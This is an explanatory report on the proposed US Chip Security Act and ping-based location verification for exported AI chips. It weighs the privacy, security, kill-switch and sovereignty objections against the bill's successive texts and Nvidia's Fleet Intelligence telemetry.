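# Privacy, civil liberties and sovereignty objections to location verification on AI chips

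## What is location verification for AI chips, and what would the law require?

Location verification is any method of checking that an exported AI chip is in the place the US government approved it for. These chips are costly processors, many of them made by the American company Nvidia, that data centres use to train and run AI models. The United States restricts their sale to China, and smugglers evade the restriction by routing chips through other countries. Since May 2025, lawmakers from both parties have been trying to pass the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to show that exported chips have not been diverted. In early December 2026 the bill was not yet law, but congressional leaders were preparing to attach it to the annual defence act.

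### Export controls and diversion

The controls are meant to keep adversaries, especially China, from developing and using advanced AI. The Trump administration allows Nvidia to sell China the H200, one of its older chips, as Chow noted in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026), but the most powerful chips cannot legally be exported there. This creates a market for diversion, which means moving a legally exported chip to a place or user for which it was not approved.

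Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described the usual smuggling method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A distributor or shell company in a third country, such as Malaysia, imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then vanishes. Shipments range from a handful of chips to as many as 10,000. Transformer also cites a Financial Times investigation that traced $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China over three months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion, but *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls the diversion indisputable, though it says nobody knows the exact volume.

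The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, is responsible for stopping this smuggling, but it has very few people and little money to do so. Export papers record where a chip went first, but the smuggling happens later, often between two companies with no presence in the United States. To catch it by inspection alone, officials would have to visit data centres in many countries, count the chips, and return often enough to notice when some were missing. CSET rates physical inspection as one of only two workable methods, but expects it to cost more than an electronic check and to scale worse as the number of chips abroad grows.

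### How a ping-based check works

CSET considers ping-based verification, also called delay-based verification, the other workable method. It scored methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and found this one more robust than video inspections, inventory software or having owners mail in chips for examination. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early comparison of the options that predates the bill, also found it the most promising approach.

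To check a chip's location, a landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a short message over the network and starts a clock. The chip replies with an attestation, a cryptographic proof that it is a particular genuine chip, made with a secret key stored inside the processor. In a sound design, the server's message contains a fresh random number that the chip must sign, so that nobody can prepare the reply in advance. When the reply arrives, the server stops the clock and checks the signature. This gives the chip's identity and the round-trip time.

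The time limits the distance, because no signal travels faster than light. If the round trip takes a time *t* and the signal moves at speed *v*, the chip can be at most this far away:

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* ÷ 2

The round-trip time is divided by two because the signal has to go out and come back. If a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds on each leg. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Signals in glass fibre move at roughly two-thirds of that speed, so the limit falls to about 1,000 km if the message went by fibre. The 1,500 km limit holds however the message travelled, because no signal can go faster than light.

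Either figure is enough to rule out mainland China, since even the island of Hainan, off China's south coast, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. But neither figure can show which country the chip is in. A circle with a 1,000 km radius around Singapore includes both Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, and Jakarta, about 900 km away, so a chip that the US approved for Malaysia could be in a nearby part of Indonesia and give the same result. More landmark servers narrow the area, because the chip must be where all the circles overlap, but they still don't give an address. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a series of these servers in data centres around the world.

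A quick reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one proves very little, because busy networks, indirect cable routes and the time the chip needs to compute its signature all add delay. A failed check is therefore a reason to ask questions and perhaps send an inspector. CSET sees similar value in the system, which would generate leads for physical inspections and raise smugglers' costs. In the same report, CSET warns that location verification has significant shortcomings, which it believes have had too little attention.

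Satellite positioning is not a workable alternative because GPS signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre and are too easy to fake, according to both Transformer and AI Frontiers.

According to Transformer, researchers at IAPS estimate that the firmware update needed for location verification might cost less than $1 million. They also estimate that the network would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The actual cost might be lower, since a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used Google's ordinary cloud servers. CSET is more guarded, calling the cost feasible but "non-trivial".

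The industry has expressed more doubt in public than it apparently has in private. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had assured him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. The H100 demonstration is firmer evidence than either statement, but it is still some way short of a service that covers every exported chip.

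### The bill as introduced in May 2025

Republican senator Tom Cotton sponsored the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), S. 1705, dated 8 May 2025. Reuters reported in *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) that eight House members of both parties introduced a companion bill, H.R. 3447, a week later. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, sponsored the House bill.

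The House text, which the legislative database AGORA reproduces in full as *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), covers advanced chips in two categories of the US export control list (3A090 and 3A001.z), computers in two matching categories (4A090 and 4A003.z), and any successors to these. Within 180 days of the bill's becoming law, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require every such product to carry "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" before anyone exports it, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical mechanism. The text allows any technique that is feasible on the day the law takes effect.

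Any company with an export licence would also have to tell BIS promptly if it obtained credible information that a chip was somewhere other than the place on the licence application, had gone to a different user, or had been tampered with. Commerce could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and could require licence holders to supply the information. Much of the later criticism concerned a second stage, in which Commerce would study further mechanisms and might then require them.

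### The committee text of March 2026

The bill changed a good deal in the House. The *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), a working draft dated 15 July 2025, already listed pings as one of several acceptable mechanisms. (ANS stands for "amendment in the nature of a substitute", a complete replacement text.) Six weeks later, a version proposed as an amendment to that year's defence bill extended the deadline from 180 days to one year (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025).

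Both changes remained in the substitute that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved on 26 March 2026, by a vote of 42 to 0 according to the bill history in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the substitute's main clauses and compares them with the original. Rehman is a blogger who disclaims any legal training and wants a stricter law, but on the central duty the quotations closely match the wording that Huizenga offered three months later for the 2027 defence bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

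That duty has changed slightly since the original 2025 text, which required the mechanism to verify location. The later texts require it to allow reliable verification of whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern". The June amendment defines this as any country under a US arms embargo, including China, plus any other country the Secretary adds. In the Singapore example, a 10-millisecond reply cannot confirm that the chip is still in Malaysia, but it can confirm that the chip is not in China, which may be all the later wording requires.

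The mechanisms on the list, in the June wording, are these:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic statements by a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable, confirming that all the chips are accounted for;
- ping-based verification through a trusted landmark server;
- other mechanisms, or combinations, that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern.

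(The text calls the company statements "attestations". They are assurances from people and have nothing to do with the cryptographic proof that a chip produces.)

Commerce could satisfy the law with audits, or with company statements where an American cloud firm runs the data centre itself. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that supports the bill, presents the audit option as protection for data centres with no outside network connection, where a ping could not reach the chips. The methods differ greatly in what they disclose about a chip's user, and objections to pings concern a method the bill permits but does not require. Critics can fairly point out, though, that Commerce could still require pings for every covered chip.

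The June wording lets the Secretary of Commerce choose the verification method and set different requirements for different regions and parties. Supporters sometimes say that companies would choose the method themselves, as the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* does. Commerce could let companies choose, and CSET recommends that it do so for a trial period, but companies would have no right to choose.

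Other deadlines are also later than in the original. Rehman points out that the study of further mechanisms is now due after two years instead of one, and that Commerce "may" act on its findings, where the original wording was "shall". The reporting duty has moved from 180 days to one year and has a new trigger. Companies would have to inform BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern, after a reasonable time to check or repair it. This covers more cases than the old test, which required credible information. The final rule must include this duty under the March text, but only "may" include it under the June amendment.

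Huizenga's June amendment adds further limits. Commerce would first have to consult the public and report to Congress within 210 days, then publish draft rules within 270. The requirement would apply only to data-centre products and would exclude central processing units, network switches and chips inside the United States. The amendment does not direct Commerce to demand physical changes to hardware. The Secretary could waive the whole scheme, with 30 days' notice to Congress, if he or she found that it unduly burdened American competitiveness and certain other conditions were met. The amendment is good evidence of what its sponsor wanted in the summer of 2026, but it does not show that the House adopted this wording.

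### Where the bill stood in December 2026

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that the government "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. The recommendation imposed no requirements on companies.

A bill like the Chip Security Act can wait years for its own vote, so its backers turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy act that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Chow reported that by mid-July 2026 the Chip Security Act was one of three bills set to go into the Senate version. The other two were the AI Overwatch Act, which concerns sales of the most powerful chips, and the Match Act, which concerns China's access to chipmaking equipment. By 15 October the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had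 approved the Senate's. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two texts. In mid-November the three chip bills were still only candidates for inclusion.

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time. Politico called it a significant endorsement, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), a secondhand account that draws on Bloomberg, reports that Scott's was the last approval the leaders needed and that they expected to release the defence package within days.

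On 4 December the final text was still to come, so it was not yet known which version of the Chip Security Act, if any, Congress would vote on. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who heads an advocacy group called The Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65% chance of passing. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thought President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants its military spending.

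Opponents of a mandate make three objections. They fear that checking chips' locations would let a government watch the people and firms that use the chips. They warn that the mechanism could give attackers a way in, or let someone other than the owner switch chips off remotely. And they expect other countries to see American checks on hardware inside their borders as an affront to their sovereignty, and expect buyers there to look for chips elsewhere.

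## Would it let a government watch the people and firms that use the chips?

The May 2025 text would let Commerce keep a record of where chips are and who uses them, and the fear of surveillance starts with that record. A single check shows the government that one chip was roughly where it should have been on a certain day, but an up-to-date register of all the chips would show which companies abroad are building AI capacity, how much they have and where they keep it.

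### The case for worrying

In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office examined the version of the bill that the House committee approved in March. It found that even firms that make, sell or transfer advanced chips without needing an export licence would have to give Commerce information on request. Commerce could ask often, because the office expected these firms to have the information already and to spend little on answering.

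Once officials have a register, they can use it for things other than catching smugglers. This part of the argument is a prediction, since the register doesn't exist yet, but events of the past year give it some support. Nvidia announced its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as an optional aid for running data centres. Less than a year later, the company said it would make the software compulsory for one group of foreign customers, to help with US export audits. The same announcement described a new team, under a vice president for global intelligence, that will work with the intelligence and national security community. Three days later, in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia was "firmly committed to sharing information" with the US government. Huang was talking about smuggling and did not offer to hand over customers'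 operating data, but a foreign customer could reasonably wonder how much Nvidia would share.

The government is increasingly interested in who uses a chip, as well as where it is. In November 2026 BIS issued rules meant to stop Chinese firms and others from getting around the controls by renting chips remotely in third countries. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that a location check cannot identify who is renting a chip. Officials enforcing the rules will therefore need information about customers, and they may seek it from whatever system already monitors the chips.

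American privacy law would offer little help to a foreign firm that objected. The Privacy Act of 1974, the main statute on records that federal agencies keep about people, protects US citizens and permanent residents. A later act extends some of its remedies to citizens of certain allied countries, but neither act protects companies.

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and said publicly that American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) reported this in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* without adding an argument. China is the main target of the export controls, so its complaint is weak evidence of what worries ordinary customers.

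AI Frontiers reported that other critics have compared location verification to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. That comparison concerns access to what people write or compute, but a government could keep a register of chip locations without that access. The most detailed reply from the bill's supporters is *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. It addresses people who worry about location itself but doesn't name any of them.

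### Whose location is it?

Most of the covered chips are in company-owned data centres. The export controls target specialised products such as the H100, which AI Frontiers contrasts with the standard graphics chips in gaming computers. But in October 2023, Nvidia said in a regulatory filing that new export rules also covered the GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card sold in shops. The 2025 bill defines its scope by export category, so it could have covered such cards. Huizenga's June 2026 amendment is limited to data-centre products, which should exclude gaming cards.

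A chip's location is also different from its user's location. If a student in Jakarta rents time on a chip in Malaysia, pinging the chip does not reveal where the student is. Small operators probably have the most to lose. If a university laboratory or a human rights group keeps one AI server in its own office, the register would show its address and that it owns the server. Larger companies have a commercial interest in keeping their chip counts secret from rivals.

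### What each method discloses

The later versions of the bill leave room for mechanisms besides audits, company statements and pings. These could include telemetry software, which reports operating data such as a chip's temperature and power use. All these methods are very different for users.

| Method | What it discloses | Who receives it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ping | Which chip replied, and how far it can be from the server | Whoever runs the landmark servers | As often as the rules require |
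| On-site audit | The number and identity of the chips, plus anything else the auditor sees | The auditor, who reports the result | Periodically |
| Company statement | That the company can account for all its chips | Commerce | Periodically |
| Telemetry software (Fleet Intelligence) | Serial numbers, internet addresses, power use, memory use and chip activity | Nvidia and its customer | In near-real time |

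Pings are among the mildest options in the bill for honest users, though Newsroom America describes them as the toughest, and they may be for smugglers. The chip's signed reply contains nothing about the work the chip is doing. The server also receives an internet address, usually that of the data centre's network. Regular pings would show when a chip stops answering, but not whether someone has moved it, switched it off or disconnected it.

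An auditor might visit only once a year, but besides counting chips could see how the operator has connected them, what other equipment is in the building and which customers rent space there. Rehman wants inspections to be random or at very short notice, because an operator with plenty of warning can move things before the auditors arrive. That would make audits better at catching smugglers, but also more intrusive for operators and customers who aren't smuggling.

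A company statement discloses the least, but a foreign cloud company could use one only if Commerce considered the company reliable. Otherwise, it would have to accept one of the more revealing methods.

### Fleet Intelligence

Telemetry software discloses the most, and customers already run Nvidia's version, Fleet Intelligence, on more than 100,000 chips. Customers install a small program, called an agent, on each machine. The agent collects data and streams it to Nvidia's cloud service, which displays it on a dashboard. Nvidia says the agent is read-only, meaning it cannot change a machine's settings. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, and customers can save a sample of the output to see what the agent would send.

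The service also checks daily that each chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. This check, called attestation, works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newer chip families. The service can monitor older Hopper chips, such as the H100, but cannot confirm their identity in the same way.

According to Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale*, the agent records each machine's name, its private and public internet addresses, and the serial numbers of its chips and disks. It also repeatedly measures temperature, power, memory use, traffic between chips, and how busy the different kinds of circuit are. Nvidia says the energy readings help customers understand "which workloads or tenants consume the most power over time". Readings from the tensor cores, which do most of the arithmetic in AI, help customers analyse how well they are training or running models.

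The list does not include the models or the data that customers feed into them. Even so, someone with these readings could infer a lot about how the chips are used. Thousands of linked chips running at full power for weeks are probably training a large model. If the load rises every morning and falls every night, the chips are probably answering users' requests, and the hours suggest which part of the world the users live in. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, accepts that power patterns "could reveal AI training schedules".

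The list has no separate entry for location, although a public internet address gives a rough indication. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, customers sort their machines by data centre, state or country themselves. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, drawing on Reuters, described another way to locate the chips, in which the software times messages between the customer's system and Nvidia's servers. Nvidia had not formally confirmed this. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, also drawing on Reuters, said the method was about as accurate as looking up an internet address.

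When Nvidia announced the software in December 2025, the company called it "opt-in" and "customer-installed" and said its chips contained no hardware tracking technology. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that by May 2026 Nvidia was promoting the software as a free service for managing large groups of chips. In early November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers had to join Nvidia's monitoring programme to qualify for official partner status.

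Then, on 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The company described the software as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It also said it would continue its own checks at customers' sites.

Voltgrid News noted that the announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which chips the rule covers or what happens to operators that refuse. The announcement also did not specify whether BIS could get the data outside an audit, which is the most important gap for privacy. An operator that shows an auditor a list of chips and locations discloses very little about its business, but a direct feed from Fleet Intelligence would also give BIS the readings on power and activity.

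Customers may have little choice but to accept the software. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would use Fleet Intelligence if it helped get chips approved. His main concern was that the new US rules would delay business with honest customers. This is only one seller's view, but it suggests that customers who need Nvidia's chips will agree to a lot of monitoring.

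Nvidia imposed this requirement without the Chip Security Act. If a law required only a simple ping, the ping would disclose much less than the software some foreign customers will have to install anyway.

### Do the supporters' replies hold up against the bill?

Supporters say the check would find only a chip's rough location. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that a timed check would reveal "not even where exactly the chip is". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund puts the precision at about 50 miles, while Voltgrid News reports that CSET puts it at about 20 miles at best. A circle with a 50-mile radius around Singapore covers the whole island and the data centres across the strait in Johor, Malaysia, so a result that coarse could not identify a building.

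The precision of the result depends on the network of servers, though. To guarantee that a chip is within 50 miles (80 km), a server must get a reply in about half a millisecond, so the server has to be in or near the same city. A regulator that only wanted to rule out China could use a few distant servers and learn much less. But it could add more servers later, so users could rely on the result staying coarse only if the rules limited its precision.

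A bigger problem with this reply is that BIS already has a much more exact location on paper, because companies name the chip's destination when they apply for a licence. If a chip responds from roughly the right area, officials can assume it is probably still at the address on file, so a coarse ping does little to make the register less exact.

The claim that the government could not see what the chips are computing is stronger. It is true of a ping, because the reply contains no information about the computation. It is only partly true of telemetry software, which would not reveal a customer's model but could reveal when the customer was training one. The Action Fund argues that people who accept this kind of monitoring for commercial reasons should accept a less revealing check for national security. The comparison is fair in terms of the amount of data shared, but a company that shares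 data with its supplier to keep its machines running has not agreed to share it with a foreign government.

Supporters also say that companies would hold the data. According to the Action Fund, agencies would get no live feed, and companies would notify them only on credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The Heritage Foundation likewise argues that companies would have to report possible diversions without surrendering customers' data. Most checks may work that way, but the 2025 text does not guarantee it, because it would also let Commerce build its own register and demand the information to fill it. The later texts would also require companies to report failed checks, so a long network fault could put an honest operator in the government's files.

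Smugglers are also hard to catch if the data stays with companies. The Action Fund itself quotes David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it is profitable. If that is right, the government has good reason not to let them do all the checking. CSET recommends that a single body, which could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, track where each chip should be, even after it changes hands several times. This would close a gap that smugglers use, but it would require the kind of lasting record that critics fear.

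BIS would not have the staff to watch every user closely. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would create work for ten more full-time employees, who would also write rules, process licences and look for unlicensed exporters. But a small staff can search a large database, and other agencies could search it if the law let them.

The 2025 bill contains some protection. If Commerce required additional security mechanisms in the second stage, it would have to prioritise privacy and confidentiality, according to LegisTrack, a website that summarises legislation. This instruction would not cover the basic location check, which comes in the first stage and is the part of the bill that worries critics most. It also sets no date for deleting records and does not specify who may see them or what else they may use them for. As of 4 December 2026, Congress could still add such limits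 to the final text.

Audits work well for data centres with no outside network connection, but their operators would have to let an inspector into the building. For a secret or commercially sensitive site, that could be more intrusive than a remote location check.

### Privacy by design and privacy by promise

Some of these protections would hold even if the people running the system wanted to break them. The server cannot extract a customer's data from a ping, because the reply does not contain it, and the timing limits how precisely the server can estimate distance. The published code for Nvidia's agent protects customers differently, by letting them check what leaves their machines, but they can't use it to check what Nvidia does with the data afterwards.

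Limits on storing and sharing the data depend on contracts, company policy and law. Fleet Intelligence keeps data for 365 days by default, though customers can change the period. Nvidia promises in the data-processing terms for its cloud services that it will try to redirect government demands for a customer's data to the customer. If those terms apply to Fleet Intelligence, they give customers some protection, but they don't guarantee that Nvidia will succeed in redirecting a demand.

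A better design would keep most of the data away from Nvidia and the government. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers, mainly to avoid conflicts of interest. The same arrangement could protect privacy if the third party deleted each successful result and told BIS only about chips that failed. BIS would then get leads without a running record of the chips that passed, though it would still have the licence applications, which name the original buyer and destination.

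## Would it create a security weakness or a way to switch chips off remotely?

People who object to location verification on security grounds often conflate the claim that attackers could exploit the code that answers a landmark server with the claim that the check leads to a kill switch, which would let someone other than the owner disable a chip remotely. The trade press sometimes blurs them too. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists geofencing next to pings as a way to track chips, although geofencing limits what a chip does outside a set area and a ping only takes a measurement. A chip could have either a badly written location check or a kill switch without the other, so each claim needs its own evidence.

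### Could attackers exploit the check?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American policy group, made the fullest case that location verification could create a security weakness, in response to the bill as introduced in May 2025. It notes that companies sell the same chips at home and abroad, so a mechanism meant for exports would also end up in American and allied government, military and infrastructure systems. Attackers who found a flaw in it might learn where those chips are, or break into the systems that depend on them and disrupt them. The Center warns that a shutdown in health care could endanger lives if there were no proper backup. Old chips could keep the flaw for years, and security teams already struggle with equipment that is no longer supported.

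This is a prediction, and the Center names no flaw in any existing location check. But the successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips doesn't refute it. A small team of generalist software engineers built that prototype in a few weeks, according to the Foundation for American Innovation (2025), a think tank that supports the bill. Their work shows the method is practical, but not how well a finished version would resist a hostile government's hackers. Any new code can contain mistakes, and the law could put this code on a very large number of valuable machines.

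Later drafts of the bill reduce the danger. Huizenga's June 2026 amendment, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, exempts chips inside the United States and products not meant for data centres. The exemption should apply to the chips in hospital scanners, but not to those in a foreign data centre that a hospital relies on. It removes only the legal duty, so Nvidia might still include the location code in American chips, perhaps switched off, if it decides that one version of its firmware is cheaper to maintain than two.

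The Center also expects chips to need extra components and more power. That could be true of a hardware mechanism, which the original bill allowed, but it seems unlikely for a ping, which only requires the chip to sign a short message from time to time.

### What would the check add to a chip?

Supporters reply that the chips already have most of the capabilities that location verification needs. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund notes that Nvidia sells attestation as part of confidential computing, which keeps a customer's data private even from the company running the machine. The Fund says a software update could extend attestation to location, "introducing no new hardware vulnerabilities".

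This is a good answer on hardware, but software can have vulnerabilities too. A working system would need several things that a chip with attestation does not have today:

- New code has to handle the exchange. AI Frontiers reports that the chips would need new firmware to communicate with landmark servers. Firmware is low-level software that runs on the chip itself, so a mistake there can do more damage than one in an ordinary program, which the operator can isolate or delete. The June 2026 text allows either.
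- The chip already has a secret key, but it also needs a way to recognise a genuine landmark server. Otherwise, it might answer anyone who asked.
- The machine needs a network connection. In the version that the Foundation for American Innovation describes, the chip contacts the servers, so an operator would not have to accept incoming connections from outside.
- Someone has to run the landmark servers and store the results.

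The stored results may be the most attractive target, because an attacker could learn more about where American chips are by breaking into a central register than by attacking chips one at a time. The June 2026 amendment still lets Commerce keep such a register. CSET proposes having a certified third party run the servers, but that would only move the risk to the third party unless it also deleted old results.

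Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip could potentially extract its key. They propose identifying chips by hardware characteristics instead, and their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. A stolen key would mainly make the location check unreliable, which is more of a problem for regulators than for honest owners. But cloud customers rely on attestation to know that their data is on a genuine chip, and a location mandate would give smugglers a new reason to try to defeat attestation.

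CSET, the most useful independent source on the method, considered security when it rated pings highly. But its rating only compares ways to find chips, so it doesn't establish that a chip with the check is as secure as one without it.

The bill would not require anyone to settle this question before the checks began. The May 2025 House text, which AGORA reproduces, requires Commerce to analyse "the potential for the introduction of new vulnerabilities", but only for the additional mechanisms it might require in the second stage. The June 2026 amendment is similar, although it makes Commerce consult cybersecurity experts before the first stage. One protection has also become slightly weaker. The July 2025 House draft provided that nothing in the act directed Commerce to require a mechanism that would "undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip, but by June 2026 the wording was "meaningfully undermine".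 A public, independent review of the code, before any company had to install it, would be better evidence than either side's present arguments.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

In August 2025, shortly after China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about alleged tracking and remote shutdown, the company's chief security officer, David Reber, set out its position in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The post denies that Nvidia's chips contain backdoors, kill switches or spyware and argues that they never should.

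Reber mainly argues that companies should fix vulnerabilities and never create them on purpose. When researchers found Spectre and Meltdown, two serious flaws in computer processors, governments and industry worked together to remove the risk. Good security also relies on several layers of protection, so that one failure cannot bring down a whole system. A kill switch is a single point of failure, because anyone who gained control of it could disable every chip it controlled. Reber compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car.

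These are strong arguments against kill switches, but the post does not mention location verification. It defends software for diagnostics and performance monitoring, as long as customers know about it and consent. Reber wrote that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". The Action Fund quotes this sentence to argue that Nvidia's reasoning permits a ping, but it leaves out the word "optional". The omission matters because a legal mandate would take the option away.

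Nvidia has since weakened its own distinction by deciding to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds. The company evidently believes it can require monitoring software without making its chips unsafe. It could still object to a particular government design, but would have to explain what was wrong with it.

A backdoor is a way around the owner's control, whether or not it is secret. The Action Fund's definition, "hidden, undocumented system access", is too narrow, because the Clipper chip, which the Action Fund itself calls a backdoor, was a publicly announced government programme. The Action Fund argues that a ping would be open and under the owner's control. A ping that works as intended doesn't get around that control, because the server receives an answer to one question and gains no access to the machine.

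Giving owners control over the software can make smugglers harder to catch, since a smuggler who controls a chip can also remove the software. A regulator could accept this and treat a chip's failure to report as a reason to inspect. If it instead required software that owners could not remove, the check would be closer to the permanent, uncontrollable feature that Reber objects to.

### Is this another Clipper chip?

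Reber and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy both cite the Clipper chip as a warning. The National Security Agency developed the technology, and the US government proposed it in 1993 as a way to encrypt phone calls and data while letting law enforcement listen when it had legal authority. Two government agencies would each hold half of the key to every device, and investigators could combine the halves to decrypt a conversation.

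In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, published details of a serious flaw in the design. Support in Washington faded, and the government eventually abandoned the scheme. Only one commercial phone included the chip, according to the Center.

The Center says the flaw "allowed unauthorized access through this very backdoor", but Blaze showed that it let users keep the encryption while defeating the government's means of access. The flaw helped people escape surveillance and did not help outsiders listen in, so it is better evidence that the targets of a mandated mechanism may get around it. It also supports the Center's broader warning, since a powerful agency with a lot of expertise had produced a design with a serious mistake.

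The comparison is weaker on what an attacker could gain. Clipper gave access to the content of communications, while a ping reveals only a chip's identity and the farthest away it could be. Clipper also depended on a store of keys that could unlock people's conversations. In a ping system, the secret key stays in the chip, and the server needs only public information to check the chip's signature. A thief who copied the server's files might learn where chips were, but could not use them to read a customer's data or take control of a chip.

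The Action Fund makes this point about content and adds two others. It correctly notes that a ping needs no new hardware. It also argues that Clipper was a secret government programme, while companies would run location checks openly. That contrast is only partly right. Clipper's encryption method was secret, and the June 2026 amendment does require public consultation. But the reports to Congress could include a classified annex, and Commerce would decide which methods were acceptable. Clipper was also officially voluntary for private companies, whereas location verification would be a condition of exporting a chip.

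### Does the bill contain a kill switch?

The bill's main duty does not require a way to switch chips off remotely. A chip that failed a location check would keep working as before, and the consequences would be a report to BIS and perhaps an inspection.

The kill-switch dispute comes from the second stage of the May 2025 text. Section 4(b) of Tom Cotton's Senate bill required the Commerce and Defense Departments to study methods to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The House bill gave Commerce the same task. Modifying functionality could mean slowing a chip down or disabling it, so both departments would have had a clear reason to consider a kill switch.

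The Center concluded that manufacturers would "in effect" have to install a kill switch. This skips a step, because Commerce would first have had to study the idea and find it appropriate. But under the House text, Commerce "shall" require exported chips to have any mechanism it finds appropriate, with no further vote in Congress. When opponents accused the proposal of calling for kill switches, the Foundation for American Innovation wrote in July 2025 that it did "nothing of the kind." That was true of the main requirement, but it overlooked the study, which could have led to a kill switch.

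A House working draft dated 15 July 2025, three days before the Foundation's post, already had marked changes that appear to delete the clause, along with a study of "workload verification", meaning checks on what a chip is computing. Neither is in the clean text from late August (Huizenga, 2025, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*).

| Text | Study of ways to "modify the functionality" of chips | Wording on kill switches | If Commerce finds a further mechanism appropriate |
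|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, May 2025 | Required | None | It must require it |
| House draft, July 2025 | Apparently deleted | Nothing directs Commerce to require one | It must require it |
| Huizenga amendment, August 2025 | Absent | Nothing obliges Commerce to require one | It must require it |
| Huizenga amendment, June 2026 | Absent | Nothing directs Commerce to require one | It may require it |

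The June 2026 amendment keeps the committee's change from "shall" to "may". It also drops from the original study the broad purpose of serving any national security or foreign policy objective the Secretary of Commerce chose.

The Action Fund overstates the bill's protections when it claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause it quotes is a rule of construction, meaning a rule for interpreting the rest of the law. In the June 2026 version, nothing in the section may be "construed to direct the Secretary to" require a kill switch or geofencing, but a law that does not direct an official to do something may still allow it. The same amendment requires Commerce to study "any other method" it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, lets the department require the improvements it approves, and leaves the department's other export-control powers unchanged.

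A future Secretary who wanted a kill switch could try to use that authority. A chipmaker could argue in court that Congress had singled out kill switches as something the law was not meant to require, and it would have a reasonable case. Congress could remove most of the doubt by writing that the Secretary "may not" require one under this law.

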